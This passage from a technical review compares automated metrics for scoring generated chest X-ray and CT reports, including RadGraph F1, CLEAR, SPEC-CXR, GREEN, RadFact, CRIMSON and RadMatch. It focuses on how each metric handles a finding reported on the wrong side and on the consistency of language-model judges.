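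RadGraph F1 also depends on how well the network extracts entities. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists missing categories, extraction errors and unfamiliar types of report among the limits of RadGraph F1. *RadMatch* found that RadGraph F1 agreed poorly with radiologists' total error counts on 300 candidate reports for body CT scans, with a rank correlation of only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Unfamiliar vocabulary is a likely reason, since Jain and colleagues developed the network on chest X-ray reports, but the length of CT reports may also contribute.

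### Finding patterns and image regions

Mahmood and colleagues' metric groups the words that belong to each finding before making any comparison. It represents each finding as a pattern with six slots, and the last three are location, side and severity. The example pair differs only in the side slot.

A program fills the slots using a chest X-ray lexicon that clinicians compiled. It looks for the names of findings and the words that modify them, groups these into phrases, and checks for negation. It then adds details that follow from general medical knowledge, such as the alveoli (the lung's air sacs) as the location of an alveolar finding, even if the report doesn't mention them. The lexicon also maps different phrases for a finding to one standard name, so rewording should matter less than it does in RadGraph F1. Mahmood and colleagues report an extraction error rate of around 3%, mostly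 from misread negations.

The metric can compare whole patterns or leave out some of the later slots. The example pair has an F1 of 1 when the metric compares only the name and presence of the finding, and 0 when it also compares location and side. If only the severity were wrong, the F1 would stay at 1 until the metric included severity, the last slot, and would then fall to 0.

This is a much clearer signal than 0.75, but it is also crude. A pattern either matches or doesn't, so writing "mild" instead of "moderate" lowers the score as much as omitting an effusion. Radiologists often disagree by one grade, so whole-pattern F1 will penalize many differences that don't matter.

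The second half of the metric uses the image. A detection program draws a box around each of 36 anatomical regions on the X-ray. Each pattern then gets the box of the region that it names. If $B_c$ is the candidate's box and $B_r$ the reference's, the overlap is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of } B_c \cap B_r}{\text{area of } B_c \cup B_r}.$$

A box on the right and a box on the left barely overlap, so the example pair gets about 0. Partial agreement gets partial credit, so if the reference places an opacity in the right lung and the candidate places it in the right lower zone, whose box covers 40% of the right lung's box, the overlap is 0.4. When a finding occurs in several places, the program pairs the patterns to maximize total overlap.

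The metric uses the image but doesn't check whether the finding is there. The detector locates the right lung, not the effusion, and the report's wording determines which box the metric uses. If the reference and the candidate both put an effusion on the wrong side, their boxes still overlap perfectly.

The final score combines the text F1 with the average overlap. The paper describes this as an average in one place and as a sum in its formula, but the published results are averages. More seriously, the numbers given as F1 in the final comparison are the same as the precision values for anatomy in an earlier table. Using the F1 values from that table instead changes the order of two generators.

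| Generator | Published combined score | Recalculated with F1 for anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| RGRG | 0.463 | 0.487 |
| XrayGPT | 0.374 | 0.357 |
| GPT-4 tool | 0.347 | 0.368 |

Mahmood and colleagues also tested how much errors in a report lower the score. They made 500 altered copies of reference reports by reversing negations, substituting findings, and changing locations and severities. The table shows the change in each score.

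| Metric | Finding altered | Location altered | Severity altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Finding patterns with image regions | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The advantage over RadGraph F1 is large, especially for severity, but these numbers probably overstate the effect of a single error. The boxes don't depend on severity, so the 0.39 drop must come entirely from the text F1. If the drops are simple differences in score, at least 39% of the patterns stopped matching on average, so either the reports had very few findings or the alterations changed several findings at once.

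The metric's main practical limit is its fixed lexicon, because it can't compare findings that the lexicon lacks. The patterns in the test data cover 60 findings, many more than CheXpert's fourteen. Yang and colleagues cite this limit and the need for marked regions on the image as reasons to compare sentences instead.

### CLEAR and its five attributes

CLEAR, the metric of Jiang and colleagues, uses a language model instead of a lexicon. It works in three stages:

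1. A language model labels thirteen conditions in each report as positive, negative or unclear. These are the CheXpert observations without No Finding.
2. For each condition that is positive in both reports, a language model extracts five attributes, using a separate prompt for each.
3. A program compares the attributes and averages the results.

The table lists the possible values of each attribute and shows how radiologists rated the extractions of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model. Correct extractions scored 1, partially correct ones 0.5 and incorrect ones 0.

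| Attribute | Possible values | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | previous, current, not given | 0.777 | 0.662 |
| Change | improving, stable, worsening, mixed, not given | 0.855 | 0.663 |
| Severity | severe, moderate, mild, mixed, not given | 0.777 | 0.570 |
| Location | list of phrases | 0.867 | 0.757 |
| Recommendation | list of phrases | 0.936 | 0.404 |

These ratings come from CLEAR-Bench, a set of 100 abnormal MIMIC-CXR reports that Jiang and colleagues built with five radiologists. Three radiologists independently labeled the thirteen conditions in every report. They settled most disagreements by majority vote and the remaining 32 labels by discussion. Other radiologists then reviewed the extracted attributes and corrected any errors. Two reports had no positive condition, so the attribute data cover 98. The radiologists saw the model's answers before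 giving their own, which may have made them more likely to accept doubtful ones.

An extraction error in either report can affect the comparison. If GPT-4o's 67% match rate for severity applied independently to each report, both values would be right in only about 45% of cases. However, similar wording will often lead to the same error in both reports, and the values will still match.

In the example pair, both reports are positive for Pleural Effusion and give its severity as moderate, so CLEAR gives full marks for presence and severity. CLEAR extracts the side correctly from each report, but the wrong side can affect only the location score. CLEAR can calculate this score from word overlap, using BLEU-4 or ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L gives "right pleural effusion" and "left pleural effusion" about 0.67 because two of the three words match. The prompt also tells the model to include descriptive words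 such as "moderate" in the phrase, which raises the score to 0.75.

The way CLEAR combines several phrases creates another problem. For each phrase in the reference, it finds the most similar phrase in the candidate, then averages over the reference phrases:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{e \in R}\max_{\hat e \in C}\text{similarity}(e,\hat e),$$

where $R$ contains the reference phrases and $C$ the candidate phrases. Extra phrases in the candidate don't lower the score. If the reference has only a right effusion and the candidate has one on each side, the location score is 1. If the reference has both and the candidate has only the right one, the score is (1 + 0.67)/2 ≈ 0.83, even though the candidate misses an entire effusion.

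Jiang and colleagues also offer a location score from o1-mini, another language model, which compares the two lists of phrases and returns a number from 0 to 1. This could fix both problems, because a language model can treat left and right as opposites and an extra effusion as an error. But the prompt has no rule about sides. It defines 1 as clinically and semantically identical, 0 as completely different or unrelated, and everything else as a partial match. Two effusions on opposite sides are neither identical nor unrelated, so 0.2 and 0.7 would both be reasonable scores.

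The reported validation doesn't show whether the o1-mini scores handle sides well. Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between those scores and the radiologists' ratings. That number can be reproduced from four pairs of averages, for two models and two attributes (location and recommendation). One of the four, Llama's recommendation score, is far below the others and largely determines the result. The same calculation gives ROUGE-L a correlation of 0.977, although ROUGE-L gives a wrong side 0.67, so a metric can have a high correlation and still handle sides poorly. The radiologists were also rating how well the models extracted attributes from one report, not how well a candidate agreed with a reference.

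CLEAR also loses detail about severity, because it records one severity per condition and uses "mixed" if the report gives several. "Small left and large right effusions" and "large left and small right effusions" are both mixed, so they match exactly. CLEAR has no attribute for measurements. *ReportQA* (2026) uses fifteen attributes, including location, severity and dimension. Radiologists first list the allowed findings and attribute values for each dataset. A language model then extracts them from the reports, helps fill gaps in the list, and maps its results onto the revised list.

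### Scoring details only when the finding is right

CLEAR compares attributes only for conditions correctly marked positive in the candidate report. This avoids penalizing a missed effusion twice, for the omission and for the missing side. But a generator can then get a better location score by reporting fewer conditions.

Suppose 40 reference reports describe an effusion on one side. Generator A reports 10 of them, all on the correct side. Generator B reports 36, with 32 on the correct side. Among the effusions each generator reports, location accuracy is 1.00 for A and 0.89 for B. But A gives the correct side for only 25% of all 40 effusions, compared with 80% for B. Location accuracy is therefore meaningful only alongside a score for presence, or when calculated as a share of all the findings in the references.

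The same applies to the framework in *SPEC-CXR* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, MICCAI 2025). Three radiologists drew up its list of 89 findings and 33 possible diagnoses. *SPEC-CXR* calls these entities, a term that in RadGraph also includes body parts and descriptive words. The list covers every sentence in 81.9% of the MIMIC-CXR test reports, compared with 56.8% for CheXpert's fourteen observations.

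A language model reads the reference and the candidate together and fills in a fixed form for each entity:

- Presence is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative.
- Location and severity are each aligned, not aligned or not available.
- Comparison records whether the candidate adds or omits a comparison with an earlier exam.

Each entity has an F1 for presence and an accuracy for each other attribute. In the example pair, presence is a true positive, severity is aligned and location is not. The words "pleural effusion" get no partial credit, so the location accuracy is 0.

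The framework also counts the errors in each report. In an example from the paper, the reference has a stable small right pneumothorax, a rib fracture and a normal-sized heart. The candidate has a small left pneumothorax, an enlarged heart and no fracture. That makes four errors: the wrong side for the pneumothorax, the missing comparison ("stable"), the false finding of an enlarged heart and the missed fracture.

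Lee and colleagues checked the language model's output by hand on 50 randomly chosen pairs of reports. It was correct for presence in 91.8% of cases, location in 87.2%, severity in 84.5% and comparison in 75.3%. The model sometimes treated every sentence after "compared with" as a comparison and sometimes missed words such as "improved."

An accuracy of 87.2% for location is enough to identify a generator that often gets locations wrong, but too low to measure the error rate of one that rarely does. If the model misjudged correct and incorrect locations equally often, a generator that got 95% of locations right would appear to get only about 83% right. Lee and colleagues used the framework to compare three generators, and differences of a few points between them could partly reflect the model's misjudgments.

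The error count agrees fairly well with radiologists, but the agreement depends a lot on the language model. On the 200 report pairs in ReXVal, the error count's rank correlation with the average count of six radiologists was 0.777 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.597 using GPT-4o-mini. The choice of entities also matters, though a longer list isn't automatically better. With o3-mini, the correlation was 0.676 for CheXpert's 14 entities, 0.734 for the 122 entities and 0.694 for a list of 210 terms from another dataset. These correlations cover all errors together, so they don't show how well the framework detects laterality errors.

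A form with one location per entity handles findings on both sides poorly. If the model lists an entity more than once, the program keeps the majority verdict, or the first one in a tie. Suppose a candidate report locates the right effusion correctly but the left one incorrectly. If the model listed the two effusions separately, their verdicts would tie, and the error would count only if it came first.

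All errors also count equally. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer objected that a missed pneumothorax counts the same as a missed mild atelectasis. Lee and colleagues replied that weights would be easy to add, but that meaningful ones would have to account for the reason for the exam. This is a fair point, but counting errors equally is also a choice of weights, and doctors would rarely choose it.

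### The same wrong side in a longer report

Dilution affects these metrics to different degrees. The table compares the example pair alone with a longer report that has five findings and twenty RadGraph entities. The longer candidate is correct except for the side of the effusion, and each finding has one location.

| Score | Effusion alone | Five findings |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1, simple | 0.75 | 0.95 |
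| Finding patterns, text F1 including side | 0 | 0.80 |
| CLEAR, location by ROUGE-L | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| SPEC-CXR, location accuracy over all findings | 0 | 0.80 |
| SPEC-CXR, location accuracy for effusions | 0 | 0 |
| SPEC-CXR, error count | 1 | 1 |

Grouping words into findings reduces dilution because a report has fewer findings than words. The error count avoids dilution because it doesn't divide by the length of the report. However, it treats two errors the same in a report with three findings as in one with twenty, even though the longer report has more opportunities for error.

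Scoring findings individually makes the biggest difference over a whole test set. Suppose a generator writes 100 reports like the longer one, and 15 of them put the effusion on the wrong side. Its average RadGraph F1 is 0.9925, which looks nearly perfect, but its location accuracy for effusions is 0.85. A doctor who saw the second score would know to check the side before draining an effusion.

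## Metrics in which a language model finds and weighs the errors

CLEAR and SPEC-CXR use a language model to fill in fixed attributes. Other metrics have the model look for errors directly, and some also have it judge how much each error matters. Most of these metrics detect the wrong side in the example pair, where the candidate report puts a moderate right effusion on the left. Their scores for this pair differ widely, mainly because some count the wrong side as one error and others as two.

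### The six ReXVal categories and GREEN

Several of these metrics take their error categories from ReXVal, which has four candidate reports for each of 50 MIMIC-CXR exams. Its six radiologists counted errors in six categories:

- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location or position
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier exam that the reference doesn't make
- an omitted comparison that describes a change since an earlier exam

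They counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately in each category. Side has no category of its own, so a wrong side counts as a location error, as does a wrong lobe or tube position.

GREEN uses the same six categories. Ostmeier and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, then trained a much smaller language model to imitate its answers. The model lists the significant errors, the insignificant errors and the matched findings. A program then reads the counts from this list and calculates

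$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{M}{M + E},$$

where $M$ is the number of matched findings and $E$ is the number of significant errors in all six categories. The score is 0 if there are no matched findings. Insignificant errors have no effect.

The score for the example pair depends on whether the model also counts the misplaced effusion as a matched finding. In a GPT-4 response that Ostmeier and colleagues reprint, the candidate report places some infiltrates in the "upper dorsal" part of the right lung instead of the "upper middle" part. GPT-4 counted one significant location error and three matched findings, which did not include the infiltrates, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75. If the model treats the effusion the same way, the example pair has no matched findings and scores 0, but it scores 1/2 if the model also lists the effusion as matched.

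The prompt doesn't settle this. It also includes an instruction to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports. That can't be meant literally, because two of the six categories are for findings that appear in only one.

Two of the three matched findings in that response are normal, such as clear costophrenic sinuses (the lower corners of the chest). Correct normal findings can therefore keep the score high despite a serious error. A candidate report with a wrong-side effusion and nine correct normal findings would score 0.90.

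The smaller model is also weak on location. Its count of significant location errors differed from the six radiologists' average by 0.21 per report, compared with 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.13 to 0.16 for the individual radiologists. The radiologists had an advantage over both models because the average included their own counts. The smaller model's result is a little surprising, because one fifth of its training pairs came from a method that altered details of the reference, including locations.

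### Checking each sentence against the other report

RadFact, which Bannur and colleagues developed to evaluate MAIRA-2, compares reports sentence by sentence and has no error categories. A language model, Llama3-70B, checks whether each sentence in one report is entailed by the other, meaning that the sentence must be true if the other report is true. Precision is the share of the candidate's sentences that the reference entails, and recall is the share of the reference's sentences that the candidate entails.

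A sentence that names the wrong side scores 0 for both precision and recall, because a right effusion and a left effusion don't imply each other.

RadFact scores an omitted detail differently from a wrong one. If the reference describes a moderate right pleural effusion and the candidate has only "pleural effusion," precision is 1 because the reference entails the candidate's sentence. Recall is 0 because the candidate doesn't establish that the effusion is moderate or on the right. The distinction is useful, but it makes recall very strict, since leaving out "moderate" lowers recall as much as leaving out the effusion. If only the candidate gives a side, its sentence fails for precision even if the image would confirm that side.

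The same error can also score differently depending on how the radiologist divided the reference report into sentences. Bannur and colleagues note that "bilateral pleural effusions" entails both a left and a right effusion. If the candidate mentions only the right one, recall is 0 when the reference describes both in a single sentence, because the candidate doesn't entail that sentence, and 0.5 when the reference uses one sentence for each side.

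RadFact's language model judged entailment correctly in 92.0% of test cases, and GPT-4 did so in 93.2%. Comparing two reports takes six or seven such judgments on average. If mistakes were independent, about 40% of comparisons would contain at least one mistake. Some of these errors would cancel out over a large test set, but a RadFact score for a single report is not very reliable.

RadFact does not weight errors either, so an effusion reported on the wrong side lowers precision as much as an unsupported sentence about worn joints in the spine.

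### CRIMSON's weights and partial credit

CRIMSON, a metric from Baharoon and colleagues, is designed to count serious errors more heavily. A language model, GPT-5.2, extracts the abnormal findings from both reports. It ignores normal findings because radiologists differ in which ones they mention. Each abnormal finding gets a weight $w$ for its clinical significance: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it is actionable but not urgent, 0.25 if it is neither, and 0 if it is expected or benign. The patient's age and the reason for the exam can change the weight.

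For each matched finding, the model looks for eight kinds of attribute error:

- location or side
- severity or extent
- descriptions of shape and appearance
- measurements
- certainty
- a diagnosis that goes too far
- a diagnosis that doesn't go far enough
- change over time

An error that could change the patient's treatment or management adds a penalty of 0.5, and any other error adds nothing. Naming the wrong lung therefore adds the penalty, but writing "apical" instead of "lateral" within the same lobe does not.

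If the penalties for matched finding $i$ add up to $E_i$, the candidate gets the credit

$$c_i = w_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{w_i + E_i}.$$

Let $C$ be the total credit, $F$ the total weight of the false findings, and $W$ the total weight of the findings in the reference. The raw score is

$$S = \frac{C - F}{W}.$$

If $S$ is zero or positive, it is the final score. If it is negative, the final score is

$$-\frac{A}{1 + A}, \qquad A = F - C,$$

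which stays above −1 however many false findings the candidate contains. When nothing in the reference has any weight, $W$ is 0 and the raw score needs a separate rule. It is then 1 if the candidate's false findings also have no weight, and $-F$ otherwise.

A missing finding needs no separate penalty, because it adds to $W$ but not to $C$. A report scores zero if it calls everything normal when the patient has an abnormality that matters. Baharoon and colleagues reason that a radiologist could use such a report as a template and add the abnormal findings. A draft with a negative score would probably take more work to correct than the template.

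A moderate effusion is actionable but not urgent, so it has a weight of 0.5. In the example pair, the wrong side adds a penalty of 0.5, and the credit is 0.5 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25. Dividing this credit by the reference's total weight of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5.

Suppose instead that the language model doesn't match the two effusions. The right one then counts as missing and the left one as false, so $C = 0$, $F = 0.5$ and $S = -1$. With $A = 0.5$, the final score is −0.5/1.5 ≈ −0.33. The draft now scores below an all-normal template, although it would score above one if the model matched the effusions.

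The share of credit that a wrong-side finding keeps is $w/(w + 0.5)$, which rises with the urgency of the finding.

| Clinical significance | Weight | Share of credit kept | Credit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| neither | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The scores in the last column are in the right order, so within one report the more urgent error lowers the score more. If the reference has a tension pneumothorax and a moderate effusion, a report that puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side scores 0.78, while one that puts the effusion on the wrong side scores 0.83.

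The order reverses when the errors are in separate reports. A report whose only finding is a tension pneumothorax on the wrong side scores 0.67, compared with 0.50 if the only finding is a moderate effusion on the wrong side. A generator's average over a test set could therefore fall further for the less dangerous mistake. Making the penalty proportional to the finding's weight would fix this, because every wrong-side finding would then lose the same share of its credit.

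Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that a draft that names the correct abnormality still directs the radiologist's attention to it. This is convincing for their own examples, a slightly wrong severity and an imprecise location, but less so for a wrong side. If the draft puts a right-sided effusion on the left, the radiologist won't find it there and may or may not then notice it on the right.

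Correct findings dilute an error less in CRIMSON than in GREEN, because CRIMSON gives normal and benign findings no weight. Adding nine normal statements to the example pair leaves the score at 0.5. Other significant findings still dilute the wrong-side effusion error, and adding four correct ones of weight 0.5 raises the score to 0.90.

An error count, which avoids dilution, also agrees better than a score with the radiologists' counts in ReXVal. Baharoon and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For significant errors, tau was 0.61 to 0.71 for the CRIMSON score and 0.77 to 0.80 for a weighted count of the same errors. Ostmeier and colleagues found a similar gap for all errors, with 0.63 for the GREEN score and 0.79 for its error count.

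This comparison favors error counts because the radiologists were also counting errors. When two radiologists instead chose the better of two candidate reports, the GREEN score matched their choice in 62% of cases and the error count matched it in 57%, a difference well within the margin of error.

### RadMatch's findings, matches and rules

The main score of *RadMatch* is a count of significant errors. Where CRIMSON extracts, matches and grades the findings in a single call to a language model, RadMatch separates these steps:

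1. *Extraction.* A language model reads each report on its own and lists the findings, including normal ones. It records each finding's side, any change since an earlier exam and any measurements. It also assigns one of four tiers of clinical significance: critical, urgent, notable or routine.
2. *Matching.* In one further call, the model groups findings from the two reports that concern the same organ and the same abnormality. A program checks that every finding is either in a group or on a list of unmatched findings. If not, it repeats the call up to twice.
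3. *Grading.* Fixed rules and the language model compare the matched findings on ten attributes.

The tier depends partly on why the doctor ordered the exam. "No pulmonary embolism" is critical if the scan was meant to look for an embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) and routine if it wasn't.

| Attribute | What it covers | Compared by |
|---|---|---|
| Status | normal or abnormal | rule |
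| Laterality | left, right, bilateral or none | rule |
| Location | lobe, segment, level, device tip | language model |
| Extent | number, spread, invasion | language model |
| Grade | severity or formal category | language model |
| Appearance | shape, margins, density | language model |
| Diagnosis | what the abnormality is | language model |
| Certainty | definite, probable, possible | language model |
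| Comparison | change since an earlier exam | rule, then language model |
| Measurement | sizes, counts, densities | rule, then language model |

A match with a major difference, one that would change the patient's management, is incorrect and counts as an error, while a match with only minor differences is partly correct and doesn't count. A missing finding also counts as an error unless it is a routine normal statement, and an abnormal finding counts if the reference doesn't support it. The error takes the highest tier of any finding in the match, and the significant-error count includes every error above the routine tier.

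Under the laterality rule, it is a major difference if one report says left and the other says right, or if one says bilateral and the other gives only one side. "Bilateral effusions" counts as the same as a right and a left effusion listed separately. The candidate report can give a side that the reference doesn't without error. Omitting a side that the reference gives is a major error, unless the reference describes the finding as bilateral. For two routine findings, a wrong side is a minor error.

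In the example pair, the model extracts one effusion from each report and records "right" for the reference and "left" for the candidate. The two findings match because they have the same organ and abnormality. Under the rule, the difference in side is major, and an effusion of this size is notable, so the metric counts one significant error.

In the earlier example with three findings, where label F1 was 1, RadMatch should count three significant errors. The effusion and the pneumothorax are on the wrong side, and the tip of the breathing tube is in the right main bronchus instead of above the carina. Their severities are wrong too, but this adds no errors because RadMatch counts errors per finding. The tube error is critical because the generated report puts the tube in a main bronchus, even though the well-placed tube in the reference is not critical. CRIMSON's formula gives each matched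 finding a single weight, but the paper doesn't specify which report determines it, so the weight for this tube could be either 0.25 or 1.

RadMatch grades severity errors more leniently. Writing "small" instead of "moderate" is a minor error, while writing "small" instead of "large" is a major one. Omitting "small" or "moderate" is minor, but omitting "large" is major, which fits the different consequences of these omissions. RadMatch can also catch a swap that CLEAR misses. If the reference has a small left and a large right effusion and the candidate has the reverse, RadMatch matches each effusion to the one on the same side and records a major severity error for both.

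This tolerance creates the loophole described earlier for metrics that forgive differences of one grade. The stored record still includes those differences, so a researcher could find them by looking at the minor errors.

Separating side from location also leaves some gaps. The extraction prompt excludes directions from laterality, so "shifted to the right" has no side, and the grading prompt instructs the model never to report a difference of side. A trachea reported as shifted the wrong way could therefore go uncounted. Most tubes and lines have no laterality either, so a central line reported on the wrong side may also go uncounted.

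By contrast, the rules may be too strict about the tip of a central line. Under the grading prompt, reporting the tip in the lower superior vena cava instead of the upper right atrium is a major error, although Sharma and colleagues list both the vein and a position slightly inside the atrium as acceptable.

### One error or two

The matching rule largely determines the penalty for reporting a finding on the wrong side. RadMatch's prompt gives the example of a pneumothorax on the wrong side and requires the two findings to be matched, because leaving them unmatched would count one mistake as both an omission and a false finding. Under a prompt in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, however, findings on opposite sides don't match.

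The table shows how each choice affects the example pair's score, both alone and in a longer report that also contains four correct findings. The scores apply if each finding has its own sentence and a CRIMSON weight of 0.5, and if GREEN doesn't list the misplaced effusion as matched.

| Score | Effusion alone | Five findings |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN, one error | 0 | 0.80 |
| GREEN, two errors | 0 | 0.67 |
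| RadFact, precision and recall | 0 and 0 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| CRIMSON, one error | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| CRIMSON, two errors | −0.33 | 0.60 |
| RadMatch, one error | 1 error | 1 error |
| RadMatch, if it left the effusions unmatched | 2 errors | 2 errors |

RadMatch also needs a rule for reports with several similar findings. If the reference has an opacity in each lower lobe and the candidate has only the left one, the model must match the two left opacities and count the right one as missing. It may match across sides only when no finding on the same side remains to be matched. Without this rule, the model could pair the candidate's left opacity with the reference's right one and report a wrong side where there is only an omission.

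Naming the wrong side can reasonably be counted as one error, because the generator made one mistake and a radiologist can correct it by changing one word. It can also reasonably be counted as two, because the candidate report is then wrong about both sides of the chest, and either mistake could cause harm.

Whether a wrong side counts as one error or two also changes the generator's incentives. Suppose a generator has correctly detected an effusion but has only a probability $p$ of naming the correct side. Under RadMatch's rules, leaving out either the side or the whole effusion counts as one error. If a wrong side also counts as one, guessing the side adds $1 - p$ errors on average, so guessing always gives fewer errors than leaving it out. If a wrong side counts as two, guessing adds $2(1 - p)$ errors on average and gives fewer errors only when $p$ is above 0.5. Counting two errors therefore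 seems safer if a generator might learn from the score.

A metric should apply its chosen count consistently, but CRIMSON's published rules don't guarantee this. Suppose the reference has a right effusion and the candidate has bilateral effusions. If the model lists the candidate's effusions separately, the right one earns full credit and the left one is a false finding, so the score is (0.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0. A candidate with only the left effusion scores 0.5 if the model treats the side as an attribute error, so the candidate that found the real effusion would get the lower score.

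RadMatch counts one error in both cases. It also stores the side recorded for every finding, so a researcher who wants to count a wrong side as two errors can recalculate the total without rerunning the language model.

### Cost

*RadMatch* uses Gemma 4 31B, an open model, as its standard judge (the language model that extracts, matches and grades findings). On two consumer graphics cards, processing a pair of chest X-ray reports takes 7 to 13 seconds, and a pair of body CT reports takes 50 seconds. The CT reports are longer, and extracting their findings takes most of the time. With 32 pairs running in parallel, the average time per pair falls to 0.6 seconds for chest X-rays and 4.0 seconds for body CT.

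At 0.6 seconds per pair, scoring the 2,347 exams in the MIMIC-CXR test set would take about 23 minutes. Ostmeier and colleagues report about 1 second per report for GREEN on one data-center card, and Bannur and colleagues report 17 seconds for RadFact on four cards. ROUGE is faster, at about 0.015 seconds, but all of these metrics are fast enough for testing.

Reinforcement learning needs far more scores, because it compares several drafts for each image. Bannur and colleagues trained on 158,555 MIMIC-CXR exams. Scoring eight drafts per exam once with RadMatch would take more than eight days on the same two cards.

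### Different answers from the same model

A metric that relies on a language model can score the same report differently each time it is run. *RadMatch* tested this by scoring the same reports four times with its own metric, using Gemma 4 31B, and five times with CRIMSON, using GPT-5.2. RadMatch's count was the same every time for 99.5% of the candidate reports in each of two chest X-ray datasets and for 76% of the 300 body CT candidates. CRIMSON's score was the same every time for 62% and 50% of the candidates in the two chest X-ray datasets and for 19% of the CT candidates.

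This comparison is a bit unfair to CRIMSON, because its scores have decimals and so change more easily between runs than RadMatch's whole numbers. The intraclass correlation is a fairer measure, because it compares the variation between runs with the variation between reports. It was 0.957 to 1.000 for RadMatch and 0.919 to 0.970 for CRIMSON, so RadMatch is still more consistent, but by a much smaller margin.

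A generator's average varies little between runs. If a generator put one effusion on the wrong side in every 20 reports, it would add 0.05 errors per report. RadMatch's average for the chest X-ray datasets had a standard deviation between runs of at most 0.003, so a difference of 0.05 would be much larger than the variation. On the CT reports the standard deviation was 0.03, and the same difference could easily be noise.

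### Which language model is the judge

Changing the judge affects RadMatch's results more than repeating the run does. The table shows, for each of seven judges, RadMatch's agreement with the radiologists' total error counts in ReXVal and the average number of errors it found per report.

| Judge | Kendall's tau, ReXVal | Errors per report, ReXVal | Errors per report, body CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.82 | 1.50 | 2.55 |
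| GPT-6 Astra | 0.82 | 1.43 | 2.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.79 | 1.46 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 1.62 | 2.91 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.79 | 1.40 | 2.64 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.75 | 1.51 | 2.85 |

RadMatch's agreement with radiologists barely changes with the judge model, and the newest proprietary model is no better than an open one that a hospital can run itself. For comparison, the radiologists' agreement with each other was 0.81. But the number of errors depends a lot on the judge. On the same CT reports, GPT-4.1 finds a third more errors than Gemma 4 31B. RadMatch counts from different judges are therefore not comparable, even if both judges rank reports well.

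An eighth judge, the small MedGemma 1.5 4B, found 10.97 errors per CT report. Its matching output often failed the program's check. When this happens, RadMatch treats every finding missing from the output as unmatched, which counts correct findings as errors and can count one wrong-side error as two errors.

Other metrics depend more on which model is the judge. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, FineRadScore, which corrects a report line by line, had a tau of 0.17 with GPT-4.1 mini and 0.38 with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same chest X-ray reports. More reasoning didn't reliably help. On reports from nine types of imaging, GREEN's prompt had a tau of 0.44 when Claude Opus answered without extended reasoning and 0.20 when it reasoned the most.

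The same study found that CRIMSON agreed less well with radiologists than GREEN's prompt did, for all three judges and on both datasets. It didn't test CRIMSON with GPT-5.2, the model that Baharoon and colleagues used. CRIMSON's rules are also specific to chest X-rays, while one of the datasets covers much more. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on the ReXVal correlations alone, which are about the same for CRIMSON and GREEN.

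Judges can also differ in the weights they assign to errors. Baharoon and colleagues compared the significance levels that GPT-5.2 assigned with those of three radiologists, for errors that both had found. The levels matched in 75% to 82% of cases. Those from a version of MedGemma that was trained to imitate CRIMSON, and that hospitals can run locally, matched in 74% to 80%. Most differences were only one level, but that is enough to affect the score. If the judge rated the moderate effusion as not actionable, the wrong-side pair would score 0.33 instead of 0.50.

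A single call to a language model might be enough. *RadMatch* includes a test in which Gemma 4 31B gave the number of significant errors in one call. Its tau on ReXVal was 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the full method. For significant errors in the CT reports, its tau was 0.42, compared with 0.45.

Separating the steps therefore doesn't make the count agree much better with radiologists. The main advantage is that a reader can see which findings the errors concern. Separating the steps also helps distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. On the CT reports, the single-call count followed the radiologists' insignificant errors (0.46) as closely as their significant ones, while RadMatch's significant-error count hardly followed the insignificant ones (0.17). A reader could identify a generator that confuses left and right from RadMatch's record, but not from either count alone.

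### Errors in the reference

Like the earlier metrics, these penalize a correct candidate when the reference is wrong. If the radiologist wrote "left" for an effusion on the right, RadMatch counts a significant error against the correct candidate, and CRIMSON gives it a score of 0.5.

Omissions from the reference report are a more common problem. RadMatch treats any abnormality that the reference doesn't mention as absent, so it counts a correct extra finding as an error.

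*RadMatch* estimates how much this could affect its result that most CT generators make more significant errors than a fixed report that calls everything normal. For the best generator to tie with the fixed report, 43% and 69% of its unsupported claims would have to be acceptable on two of the CT datasets, but only 3% on a third. These figures would roughly halve if the claims were true findings that the radiologist had omitted, because the fixed report would then have missed them. The result is therefore fairly safe on the first two datasets, but a few incomplete references could reverse it on the third.

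## Tests of the metrics with deliberately altered reports

A direct way to test a metric is to change one detail of a report and see what happens to the score. Let $r$ be the reference, $a$ a copy with one wrong attribute, such as the side, and $p$ a copy that has the same meaning in different words. A metric $S$ that handles the attribute well should satisfy

$$S(a, r) < S(r, r) \quad\text{and}\quad S(a, r) < S(p, r).$$

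Label F1 fails the left-hand inequality when the error is a wrong side, because $a$ and $r$ have the same labels. Word-overlap metrics usually satisfy the left-hand inequality, since any changed word lowers the score. However, they tend to fail the right-hand inequality, because a paraphrase changes more words than a wrong side does. Correlation with radiologists' error counts tests neither inequality, because those counts combine attribute errors with missing and false findings.

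### A wrong side or level against a rewording

Prabhu and colleagues tested whether metrics score a wrong-side report below a harmless paraphrase. GREEN did so in 80.6% of comparisons for X-ray reports and 77.8% for CT reports, more often than the researchers' own embedding network. Guessing would be right half the time, so GREEN is sensitive to laterality, but in about one comparison in five it still didn't score the wrong-side report below the paraphrase.

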